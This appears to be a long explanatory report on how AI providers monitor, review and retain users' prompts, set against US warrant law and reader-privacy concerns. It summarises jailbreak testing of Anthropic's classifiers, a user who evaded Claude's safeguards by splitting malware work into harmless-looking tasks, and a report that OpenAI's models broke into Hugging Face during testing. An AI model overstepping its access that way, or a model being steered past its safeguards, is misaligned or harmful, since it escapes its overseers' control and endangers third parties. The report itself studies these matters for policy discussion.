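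The Court left the federal appeals court for Virginia's circuit to decide whether the warrant itself was valid, and its formal judgment, *Okello T. Chatrie v. United States* (2026), sends the case back there. Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026) reports that the justices also told two other courts to reconsider geofence decisions the day after the ruling.

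As of December 2026, the Supreme Court has not decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects search histories. Colorado's constitution does protect them, and Pennsylvania's highest court did not reach a majority on the question. Neither state has ruled out keyword warrants. The three Pennsylvania justices who found no right to privacy wrote before *Chatrie*, and their reliance on what users had voluntarily told Google now looks much weaker. But police in both states had obtained warrants, and a defendant will often gain little from establishing that police needed one unless courts also become stricter about what a warrant must contain.

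Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have been stricter in *Chatrie*. The warrant let officers choose which users to examine more closely without going back to the magistrate. They first asked for further data on all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. In July 2025, Google began storing Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

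### What the booksellers' test would require

The bookseller cases and the California statute require investigators to explain why they need a particular record, show that they cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere, ask for no more than they need, and persuade a judge before they see the record. These requirements are not yet a general rule of American law, because the full *Tattered Cover* test is binding only in Colorado, the federal rulings came from trial courts, and police had to show much less in the search-history cases.

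Timing is one of the most important differences. Meskis could argue her case before anyone read the invoice, but Seymour and Kurtz could object only after police had used their searches to find them. By then, excluding the evidence might have freed people responsible for terrible crimes, which judges are understandably reluctant to do. Other people whose accounts appear in the results of a keyword warrant may never find out, and they have no trial at which to object. A hearing beforehand would at least let the company speak for them.

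Suppose the novelist's husband dies and police want to read what she asked a chatbot about poisons. Under the booksellers' test, they would first have to find out what killed him, which they can do through laboratory tests without reading anybody's messages. If it was the poison in her book, they would have a real need for her questions, and a judge could let them see what she asked about that poison in the months before his death. Police would need a separate justification to see her questions about divorce or her health. A request to identify everyone in the city who had asked about the poison would be much harder to defend, unless police had some evidence that the killer had asked a chatbot about it.

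## How do AI companies check prompts for misuse?

AI companies check prompts in layers. Fast automatic tests that use little computing power run on nearly everything, slower tests that use more run on whatever the first tests flag, and people read a small part of what remains. OpenAI names four kinds of automated tool (hash-matching, blocklists, classifiers and reasoning models) and responds to reports from users. Anthropic and Google describe broadly similar systems, though the three companies differ in who reads conversations and what customers can adjust.

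Providers publish much less about the exact settings. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says it omits details that could help people evade the company's safeguards. This precaution is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how readily the system would flag a novelist who asks how a poison works.

### Fingerprints and word lists

The simplest checks look for things the provider already knows about. Hash-matching uses a formula to turn an uploaded file's contents into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known files. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so child-safety databases also use hashes that stay nearly the same when someone resizes a picture.

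Hash-matching only finds images that have already been catalogued, so providers also need classifiers to find new material. When OpenAI released its new detection tool in November 2026, it also announced measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help.

A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or web addresses, and the software reacts whenever one of them appears in a prompt. Blocklists are fast, and companies can easily explain to users why one stopped them. But a list that contained the name of a poison would treat a toxicology student and a poisoner the same way, and it would miss a threat made entirely of ordinary words.

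### From score to decision

Classifiers can handle wording that nobody thought to put on a list. Developers train a classifier on many labelled examples, such as threats and non-threats. OpenAI offers developers a free classifier, the Moderation API, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several kinds of harm. In a 2024 report for the European Union, OpenAI wrote that it used a specially trained version to check custom chatbots and conversations users had shared with others.

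A score does not decide anything until someone at the company chooses a threshold, the score at which the software acts. Suppose a provider tests a classifier on 10,000 questions about poisons, ten of which came from people planning to use one. These numbers are invented, but they show the trade-off:

| Threshold | Poisoners flagged | Poisoners missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
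| 0.9 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 600 |

Lowering the threshold catches five more poisoners and flags 580 more innocent people. A better classifier could catch more poisoners while flagging fewer innocent people, but no threshold would separate a poisoner from a novelist who types the same words. False alarms also increase with the number of innocent users, which is very large on a service like ChatGPT.

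The right threshold depends on what the provider does when a text scores above it. If the provider only sends the text to a more accurate classifier, a false alarm costs a fraction of a cent, so the threshold can be low. The provider should want much stronger evidence before closing an account. A single classifier can therefore have several thresholds, each with a different consequence.

According to Google's developer guide, developers who build on its Gemini models can choose whether to block content with a low, medium or high probability of containing harassment, hate speech, or sexually explicit or dangerous material. They can't switch off certain core protections, such as those for children.

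The guide also warns that these settings measure how likely a text is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. In its example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes worse violence. A score of 0.9 for violence therefore means that the text closely resembles what the developers labelled as violent, not that the user is very dangerous or that there is a 90% chance of an attack.

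### Asking a larger model

A reasoning model can make a more careful judgement. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one that takes a written policy and a piece of text, then reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. A company that changes its rules can rewrite the policy instead of collecting thousands of new examples and retraining a classifier.

Checking content with a reasoning model takes more time and computing power, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the model should examine. Even so, the company reported that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of its total computing power in some launches. It also found that an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could do better than the reasoning model on some complex risks.

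OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-step check for biology. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model classifies the biological information in the reply and checks whether the user may have it. A question about sourdough starters might reach the reasoning model, which should then let it through.

An earlier monitor of this kind, for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, blocked 98.7% of risky biology and chemistry prompts in a simulated test, according to CADE Project's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. The test did not account for people who tried again after a refusal, and OpenAI relied partly on human monitoring to catch them. The figure also doesn't include how many harmless questions the monitor blocked, and it is hard to judge any classifier without knowing that.

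### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published both kinds of figure for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for a narrow range of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It developed them to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer almost any question it would normally refuse.

The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. One of Anthropic's examples is that recipes for mustard are fine but recipes for mustard gas are not. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe using a language model to generate many examples of permitted and forbidden text from these rules, then training two classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop the model partway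 through. When the company learns of a new danger, it can add a rule and generate more examples.

The researchers tested the classifiers on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts and found that they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On real traffic, the classifiers raised the share of conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one in 260. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. People who attacked an earlier version for an estimated 3,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, but that version refused far too many harmless questions. At least one participant in a later public challenge found a universal jailbreak in the improved version.

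*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a newer system that reduced both refusals and computing. A check that takes very little computing runs on every exchange, using numbers the model already computes while producing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier, which reads the question and the reply together. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000, and needed a fortieth of the computing that the researchers' single large classifier did. Anthropic put the added computing at roughly 1%.

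| | First system (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The prompt and the reply, separately | The exchange as a whole |
| How it uses computing | Full classifiers on everything | A cheap check on everything, a larger classifier on suspicious exchanges |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

Some of the refused requests may have been dangerous, but so few people ask for help with nerve agents that most were probably harmless. The refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly among users. Someone who uses Claude for recipes and cover letters may never see one, while people whose lawful work is closest to the forbidden subject, such as toxicologists and emergency doctors, could see them much more often than the average of one in 2,000.

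This low rate also depends on how narrow the subject is. The same result would be much harder to get for fraud, where prompts often look ordinary. These classifiers' success is therefore good evidence that providers can screen for weapons information with little effect on most users, but weak evidence about other kinds of misuse.

### Misuse spread over many conversations

Providers argue that some misuse cannot be detected from any single message. In a report covered by Gizmodo, OpenAI wrote that it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

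A classifier that sees one message at a time cannot detect when one person has asked a suspicious combination of questions. A weapons project, for example, involves a lot of ordinary chemistry, along with buying equipment and storing materials. Someone could ask about each of these separately over several weeks. Students, factory managers and safety inspectors send the same questions, so a good classifier should give each one a low score.

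A provider could add up each user's scores, but the total would mainly show how often someone discusses a subject, and a chemistry teacher might have a very high total by the end of term. It is more useful to have a language model review the questions, or summaries of them, together and assess whether they suggest a project. Anthropic's hierarchical summarization works roughly this way. This method should clear the teacher more reliably, but it requires software to write a description of what she has been doing.

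Checks like this only work if the company can tell that several messages came from the same person, which is easy within one account but harder across accounts. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. To do this, it presumably has to compare users' details, such as phone numbers, payment cards or devices, including those of users who have done nothing wrong.

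The argument for looking across conversations is convincing in principle, especially for fraud and influence operations. The practical benefit is less clear, because providers seem not to have published how many cases they would have missed by checking one message at a time. That figure would help the public judge whether the extra records are worth keeping.

### Blocking an answer and marking a person

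Some checks affect only the answer, while others link information to the person who asked. This difference matters a great deal for reader privacy, although the same classifier can do both kinds of check.

On its consumer services, OpenAI usually responds to problematic content by warning the user or blocking the reply, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. It may also stop the user from sharing the chat. It bans accounts only in a "very limited set of circumstances", for egregious behaviour. The 2024 European report lists other measures aimed at content, such as disabling the link to a shared conversation or keeping a custom chatbot out of OpenAI's public store.

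If the provider blocks an answer and keeps no record of it, the block has no further consequences, as with a library's internet filter. The novelist would be annoyed, but she could look up the poison in a handbook.

Flagging a user's account has longer-lasting effects than refusing a prompt, since a flag can also make the system screen the user's next question more strictly. The user may not know about the flag, because a refusal does not necessarily reveal whether the account was also flagged. Providers could easily tell users when a refusal has no effect on their account, which might make people less afraid to ask sensitive questions.

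Companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products through its API can attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stands for one of their users. OpenAI advises developers to make the code by scrambling a username or e-mail address, so OpenAI does not need to learn who the person is. *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains that the company may block identifiers linked to risky or suspicious biology or chemistry. Every later GPT-5 request with a blocked identifier fails.

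According to the guide, OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier" and asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Keeping a student's name from OpenAI protects her privacy, but if she were wrongly blocked while using a chemistry app, she would therefore have less chance of regaining access than a ChatGPT user, who can appeal against a ban.

Blocking alone does little to stop someone persistent, which is the case for also marking people. A person who wants to poison a relative can ask again tomorrow, and a system with no record of the first refusal will treat the question as new. This is a good reason to keep some record of serious attempts, particularly when a user has described a victim, but a much weaker reason to record every question that came close to a threshold.

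### Who reads the conversations

OpenAI says that trained staff who know its policies review flagged conversations inside secure systems. The company limits their access to user information and requires confidentiality. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a more detailed investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

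Misuse reviewers may be employees or outside contractors. As of 2025, OpenAI said in its privacy information for businesses that specialised outside contractors bound by confidentiality obligations could review API data for abuse. Anthropic said in its help pages at that time that it limited access for enforcing its rules to designated members of its trust and safety team who needed it.

The contractors who read chats to help improve ChatGPT are a separate and much larger group. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, uses leaked documents and real prompts to describe their work. They rate replies to teach the chatbot, for instance, to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. They can see whole conversations, and one person who worked with the prompts doubted that users knew this.

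The contractors do not see usernames. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they can see, above the prompt, a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows past uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. This could be enough for a neighbour to recognise someone with an unusual job in a small town.

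Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has ruled on these allegations, and a judge would have to approve the class before the two could represent other users.

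OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a prompt, using a model called Privacy Filter, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin notes that OpenAI's own description of the filter lists missing uncommon identifiers and removing too little when there is little context as possible failures. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not respond until after the article appeared, when it pointed to a help page.

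Removing names protects users, and a contractor who rates a thousand replies a week probably has little interest in who wrote the prompts. But removing names doesn't address the complaint about consent. People can reasonably object to a stranger reading about their marriage even if the stranger never learns their name. Constantin also argues that European law supports the users. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that an organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them.

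The lawsuit seems to target this quality review, not the search for misuse. If the plaintiffs won, OpenAI might have to ask permission before showing chats to people who rate replies, but it could still let trained staff read a flagged threat. Anthropic already separates the two purposes to some extent. It told reporters that people review chats to improve Claude only if the user has turned on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some of their saved chats.

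More recently, providers have also begun examining conversations to check what the AI itself is doing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring of models to most uses inside and outside the company after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers misuse under the same heading as misalignment, which means that a model acts against its developers' intentions. A monitor generally needs to see what the user asked for to judge whether the model did what the user wanted, so providers may examine more conversations even when nobody suspects the user of anything.

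### Consumer, business and API services

The same prompt can go through different checks depending on the service. On a consumer service such as ChatGPT, the provider runs the app and holds the user's account, so it can warn users, ban them or hear their appeals directly. Consumer conversations are also the most likely to reach people who rate replies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train their models on business customers' data by default.

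Business customers usually get tighter limits on human access, which they can enforce by contract. In its 2025 privacy information for businesses, OpenAI said it could still run their data through automated classifiers, which produce labels that describe the content but don't include it. The limits on human review varied by service. An employee may therefore have more privacy from OpenAI at work than at home, though her employer may be able to see her chats.

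On an API, the provider and the developer whose product sends the prompts share responsibility for checking them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) points developers to moderation tools for checking their own users. The provider also runs its own checks and can cut off the developer's whole organisation after repeated violations. This gives a small company a strong incentive to remove a suspicious customer quickly, without checking carefully whether the suspicion is fair.

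Under Google's abuse policy for the Gemini API, automated systems look for violations, and authorised employees may then assess what is flagged. If Google finds a problem, it can contact the developer, limit their use of the service, suspend access temporarily or, as a last resort, close the account. If Google contacts the developer before restricting access, the developer has a chance to explain the problem or find the user responsible.

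Users may not know which companies handle their prompts. If a novelist asks about poisons in a writing app built on OpenAI's API, the app's developer knows who she is and OpenAI receives her question. Either company could block her access, and she may have agreed only to the developer's privacy policy.

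## What does monitoring catch, and how often is it wrong?

Monitoring has exposed real scams, propaganda campaigns and hacking operations, and OpenAI alone now files more than 20,000 reports a month about child sexual exploitation. It is much harder to say how often monitoring is wrong, because providers publish few of the necessary figures. But arithmetic suggests that when software searches a billion users for something as rare as a planned attack, nearly all the people it initially flags will be innocent.

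### How three operations came to light

The most detailed evidence of what monitoring catches comes from the threat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. The companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the company describes the cases in it as its most notable and novel rather than typical. The reports also can't show how many operations the companies missed.

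In one of the largest frauds, an app studio in China used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps while advertising their members as human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio mixed in about one real gig worker for every three personas, so someone could appear on a video call if a customer had doubts.

The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic the deception was not visible in any single exchange. The company does not say exactly how it detected the studio, but it does say that most of the accounts used Chinese proxy networks, which hide a user's location, and that its general checks for fake accounts often catch these. A provider might therefore have found this fraud from the way the accounts connected, without reading any flirtatious messages.

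Investigators needed the conversations to understand the scheme. The victims were customers who thought they were confiding in a date, and some of them disclosed a serious illness or acute distress in the exchanges that investigators sampled.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an influence operation in which stored conversations mattered more. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The first request was suspicious on its own, but OpenAI had to see both to learn that the refusal had not stopped the campaign. Investigators then searched for a hashtag from the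 status report and found matching posts on several sites. Hardly anyone had looked at them, and the most popular video on one YouTube channel had four views.

In the third case, an Iranian user built malware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran, spreading the work across free Claude accounts in 16 separate organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the project into harmless-looking web-development tasks across later, smaller sessions. This is good evidence that checking messages one at a time misses some misuse, although Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the accounts.

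Other operators were less careful. Workers in a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". They also had it write daily reports that assigned each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take at the end. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes influence accounts that asked ChatGPT to edit work reports revealing how they tried to protect their operation. A classifier could probably flag several of these messages without seeing earlier ones. Criminals who explain themselves to a chatbot are the easiest to catch, so the published cases may overrepresent careless ones.

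### Tips from outside

Providers find some cases through outside leads rather than by scanning prompts. Anthropic says in *Threat Intelligence* that some of its leads come from partners and public sources. A lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate an account, probably Russian, that wrote articles about African politics. The All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a user producing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of that material looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, so a classifier would have had trouble flagging it.

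Sometimes the evidence is on the public web. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an OpenAI investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed research institute in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from other people's work.

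When a tip identifies an account, investigators can look up what that user wrote, if the provider still has it, without having scored everyone else's prompts. These cases are therefore better evidence for keeping conversations for a while than for scanning all of them, and they support searching only particular accounts.

Even a correct ban may achieve little. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. Some of the virologists were working on making a virus more transmissible. The operator regained access within days. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. A banned scammer still loses time and money, but the number of bans is a poor measure of how much harm a provider has prevented.

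### Known images and unknown intentions

The largest figures concern child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the reporting service of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. That is 69% more than the 75,027 sent in the first half of 2025.

These totals count reports, not offenders. OpenAI says that it may report the same user or image several times, and that it files additional reports in especially serious cases. It also reports requests for such material as well as uploads. The rise could reflect more users or better detection as much as more abuse, and the totals do not show how many reports were mistaken.

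Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 15,079 reports by the company in the first half of 2026. Matching uploads against known images produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for new images produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned other matters, such as grooming or an imminent risk to a child.

Matching makes few errors because someone has already judged the known image illegal, and the software only has to recognise it. Errors can still happen, for instance if an innocent photograph gets into the database or two different pictures produce similar hashes, but a reviewer can usually catch them by comparing the images.

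Nobody has yet made that judgement about a new image. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone backed them up to Google, whose software flagged them. Google reported him and closed his account, and he lost years of e-mails and photographs as well as his phone number. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, The New York Times reported in 2022.

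OpenAI told the European Union in its 2024 report that a person reviews each image its classifier flags before the company reports it. This should catch pictures that the software has misread. It might not have helped the father, because his photographs did show a naked child, and a reviewer could not have seen from the pictures alone that the nurse had asked for them.

With most text, as with the novelist and the poisoner, the monitor has to infer why someone is asking, and even a long record may not make the reason clear. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals, work that could help scientists spot a dangerous strain early or help someone create one. Anthropic banned this researcher and others doing similar work, but wrote that it was not claiming they intended harm.

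In two more cases, involving venoms and toxins, Anthropic banned the users for connecting from places where it does not offer Claude, which is far easier to prove than a plan to make a weapon. Anthropic concluded that in highly technical fields like these, a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that it should offer its strongest biology tools only to users it has vetted.

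Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the company was searching a small group it already had reason to suspect. The proportion of harmless work would be far higher among the general public.

### When almost everyone is innocent

The base rate is the share of all users who really are what the monitor is looking for. When it is very low, even an excellent classifier will be wrong about most of the people it flags. The following numbers are invented, apart from ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users:

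1. Suppose one user in a million is planning violence. That makes 1,200 planners.
2. A classifier detects 90% of them, or 1,080.
3. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else, which is about 1.2 million people.
4. So about 0.09% of its flags are right, or one in 1,100.

If a second, more careful check keeps 80% of the true flags and only 0.1% of the false ones, 864 planners and about 1,200 innocent people remain flagged. Now 42% of the flags are right, hundreds of times the share after the first check, but the two checks together have missed 336 of the 1,200 planners.

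The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Innocent people flagged at first | Planners left after both checks | Innocent people left after both checks | Final flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 million | 864 | 1,200 | 42% |
| First check detects 99% of planners | 1.2 million | 950 | 1,200 | 44% |
| First check wrongly flags 0.01% | 120,000 | 864 | 120 | 88% |
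| Second check keeps 1% of false flags | 1.2 million | 864 | 12,000 | 7% |
| Only one user in ten million is a planner | 1.2 million | 86 | 1,200 | 7% |

Better detection finds more planners but hardly changes how reliable the flags are. Reliability depends much more on how often each check wrongly flags an innocent person. It depends just as strongly on the base rate, the share of users who are planners, but nobody knows that rate and the provider can't change it. The base rate also has almost no effect on how many innocent people the software flags.

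The most doubtful assumption is that the second check clears 999 of every 1,000 innocent people who reach it. The first classifier has picked out the innocent people who look most like attackers, such as crime novelists, war historians and angry teenagers who don't mean what they write. Clearing that many of them would take an exceptionally good check. If it clears 990, only 7% of the final flags are right.

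How many innocent people have their conversations read by somebody depends mainly on whether software or people do the second check. If software does it, reviewers open about 2,000 conversations, of which 1,200 belong to innocent people. Many people would accept that to find 864 planned attacks. If human reviewers do it, they read the conversations of 1.2 million innocent people. At ten minutes each, that would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred full-time reviewers for a year. Automating the second check therefore protects privacy as well as saving money, though a program that reads months of someone's messages has its own drawbacks.

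The example also assumes that the classifier makes only one decision about each user. A classifier that checks every message has many more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged one message in 1,000, and its errors were spread at random, it would flag about 5% of innocent users who sent 50 messages. On ChatGPT that would be nearly 60 million people. Real errors would cluster among people who write about violence, so the total would be lower, but those people would be flagged repeatedly.

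OpenAI made about 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, far fewer than the 864 planners in the example. It could be that real planners are rarer than one in a million, that the company misses more of them than in the example, or that it reports only the most serious, but the referral figure can't show which.

This arithmetic is also a reason to be careful with the accuracy figures companies publish. Suppose developers test the first classifier on 1,000 threatening messages and 1,000 harmless ones. It would flag 900 of the threats and one harmless message, so 99.9% of its flags would be right. In real use its error rates would be the same, but almost all the messages would be harmless, so a smaller share of its flags would be right.

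### What appeals reveal about wrongful bans

Every six months, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it has banned and how many bans it has reversed. These totals appear in *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and this year's release.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
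| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either change. Part of the increase in bans may come from resellers who create fraudulent accounts in bulk. Appeals may have succeeded more often because Anthropic banned people less carefully or because it reviewed appeals more thoroughly.

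Most of these bans may have nothing to do with dangerous prompts, because Anthropic also bans people for opening an account from an unsupported location or breaking its terms of service. It examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This count leaves out cases without enough detail to study, but it suggests that a figure like 11.4 million is a poor measure of misuse.

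The reversals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistaken. If every reversal corrected a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or about one in 270 bans. The true number is probably higher, because some wrongly banned people give up or open a new account, and reviewers may reject good appeals. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably far too high, since someone running 500 fake accounts has little reason to appeal. Even the lower figure means many people lost access to their work and past conversations by mistake.

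In its 2024 European report, OpenAI described an automated system that tracked each account's violations and sent warnings before a possible ban. People typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to a ban, and a person handled appeals. Human review at both stages should reduce errors, but OpenAI did not say how many remained.

### The figures that are missing

To check how well monitoring works, an outsider would need to know how many conversations a provider's software flags, how many of the flagged conversations people review, and how many flags the reviewers judge correct. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main transparency page gives these numbers. OpenAI's page covers government requests and child-safety reports, but has no worldwide totals for bans or appeals. Anthropic's page gives totals for bans and reversals but combines every reason for a ban, so readers can't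 tell from them whether Anthropic makes more mistakes when banning users for suspected violence than for their location.

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, companies must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. OpenAI's report for 2024 had a section on the subject but gave no error rate. Instead, it said that a new version of the company's moderation classifier had improved by 42% on an internal test of how well it balances catching harmful content against raising false alarms. The report did not give the starting score, and the percentage improvement alone does not show how many innocent people the classifier flags.

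More recent reports use standard spreadsheets. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the law's reporting duties include complaints and automated tools, and that the data may not be comparable between services. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, because the company believes the law doesn't apply to the others. An error rate for those features might not apply to the private conversations that matter most to reader privacy.

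European regulators may soon ask for more from OpenAI. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which subjects it to the strictest obligations of the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the resulting questions to be answered only as the Commission begins supervising the service.

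Providers have good reason to hide their exact thresholds, but a scammer would learn nothing useful from reading, for example, that the software flagged two million conversations last year and that reviewers found 3% of those flags justified. Missed cases are harder to count, because a provider usually learns about an attacker it overlooked only after the attack. It could estimate them by planting realistic test conversations, or by having people read a random sample of the conversations the software didn't flag, although that sampling would expose even more innocent users' conversations to human readers.

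## How long should prompts be kept?

Most large providers keep an ordinary conversation until the user deletes it, so they may keep it indefinitely. They defend some of this storage as a way to catch misuse, but none appears to have published evidence for any particular number of days. The cases they have described support keeping everyone's conversations for a few weeks and suspicious ones for longer, but give little support for keeping everyone's for several years.

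### What four providers keep

The table covers personal accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral AI. Its entries come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, *US privacy policy* (2026) and *Europe privacy policy* (2026); Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*; Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026); and Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025).

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) | Le Chat (Mistral AI) |
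|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Until the user deletes the chat or account |
| Deleted chats | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that reviewers have read stay for up to 3 years | No separate period |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No separate period | 72 hours | No separate period |
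| Flagged chats | Longer if OpenAI bans the content or account; no limit given | Up to 2 years | Longer if needed to prevent abuse; up to 3 years once a person has reviewed them | No separate period |
| Safety scores | No period given | Up to 7 years if the chat was flagged | No period given | No period given |
| Training data | Copies without the user's identity can outlast deletion; no limit given | Up to 5 years, without the user's identity | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats | No separate period |
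| Date of policy | 18 May 2026 (US), 24 August 2026 (Europe) | Undated | 29 June 2026, with answers updated 10 August | 28 November 2025 |

Anthropic's retention periods look long partly because Anthropic publishes them. OpenAI reserves the right to keep banned content for longer but doesn't state a limit, so a user can't tell whether that means six months or twenty years.

A user can also extend the retention period without meaning to. If the novelist clicks thumbs-down because Claude gave her a vague answer about her poison, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that click for five years. If a Gemini user who has turned off saved history sends feedback, Google also receives the previous 24 hours of chats. Staff may review them, and Google may keep them for three years, disconnected from the account.

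Deletion often leaves behind copies that no longer include the user's name. OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days does not cover chats it has already separated from the user's account. AOL's release of search queries showed how little protection removing names can give.

### Three reasons to keep the same text

Providers keep conversations so that users can return to them, engineers can train models on them, and software and staff can look for misuse. Each purpose requires keeping different text for a different length of time.

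The novelist may want to reread last spring's conversation about autopsies, and only she needs access to it, so it makes sense for her to decide how long her history is kept. Training requires the text but not her name, and it doesn't require the chats of people who object. Of these three uses, only misuse monitoring needs everyone's recent messages in a form that staff can trace to an account, and it has much less use for old messages from accounts that nobody suspects.

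When one setting or period covers several purposes, people have to accept storage they don't want to get storage they do. For example, a Gemini user who wants to stop reviewers from reading her future chats to improve the product has to switch off Google's "Keep Activity" setting. Google then keeps new chats for only 72 hours, so she can't refuse that kind of review and still keep a year of history.

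Christakis compared five chatbots in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) and found that one company stored chats for 30 days, or for five years if the user agreed to training. Deleting a chat overrode the five-year period. Christakis recommends that people be able to keep their full history with training switched off, and that agreeing to training not change how long the company stores a chat. Mistral AI already offers its API customers separate controls for storage and training (Mistral AI, *Zero data retention*).

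Users have no such choice when companies keep or review chats for safety. OpenAI keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google doesn't train models on temporary chats, but it may still have people read them to protect its users and the public.

### Zero data retention

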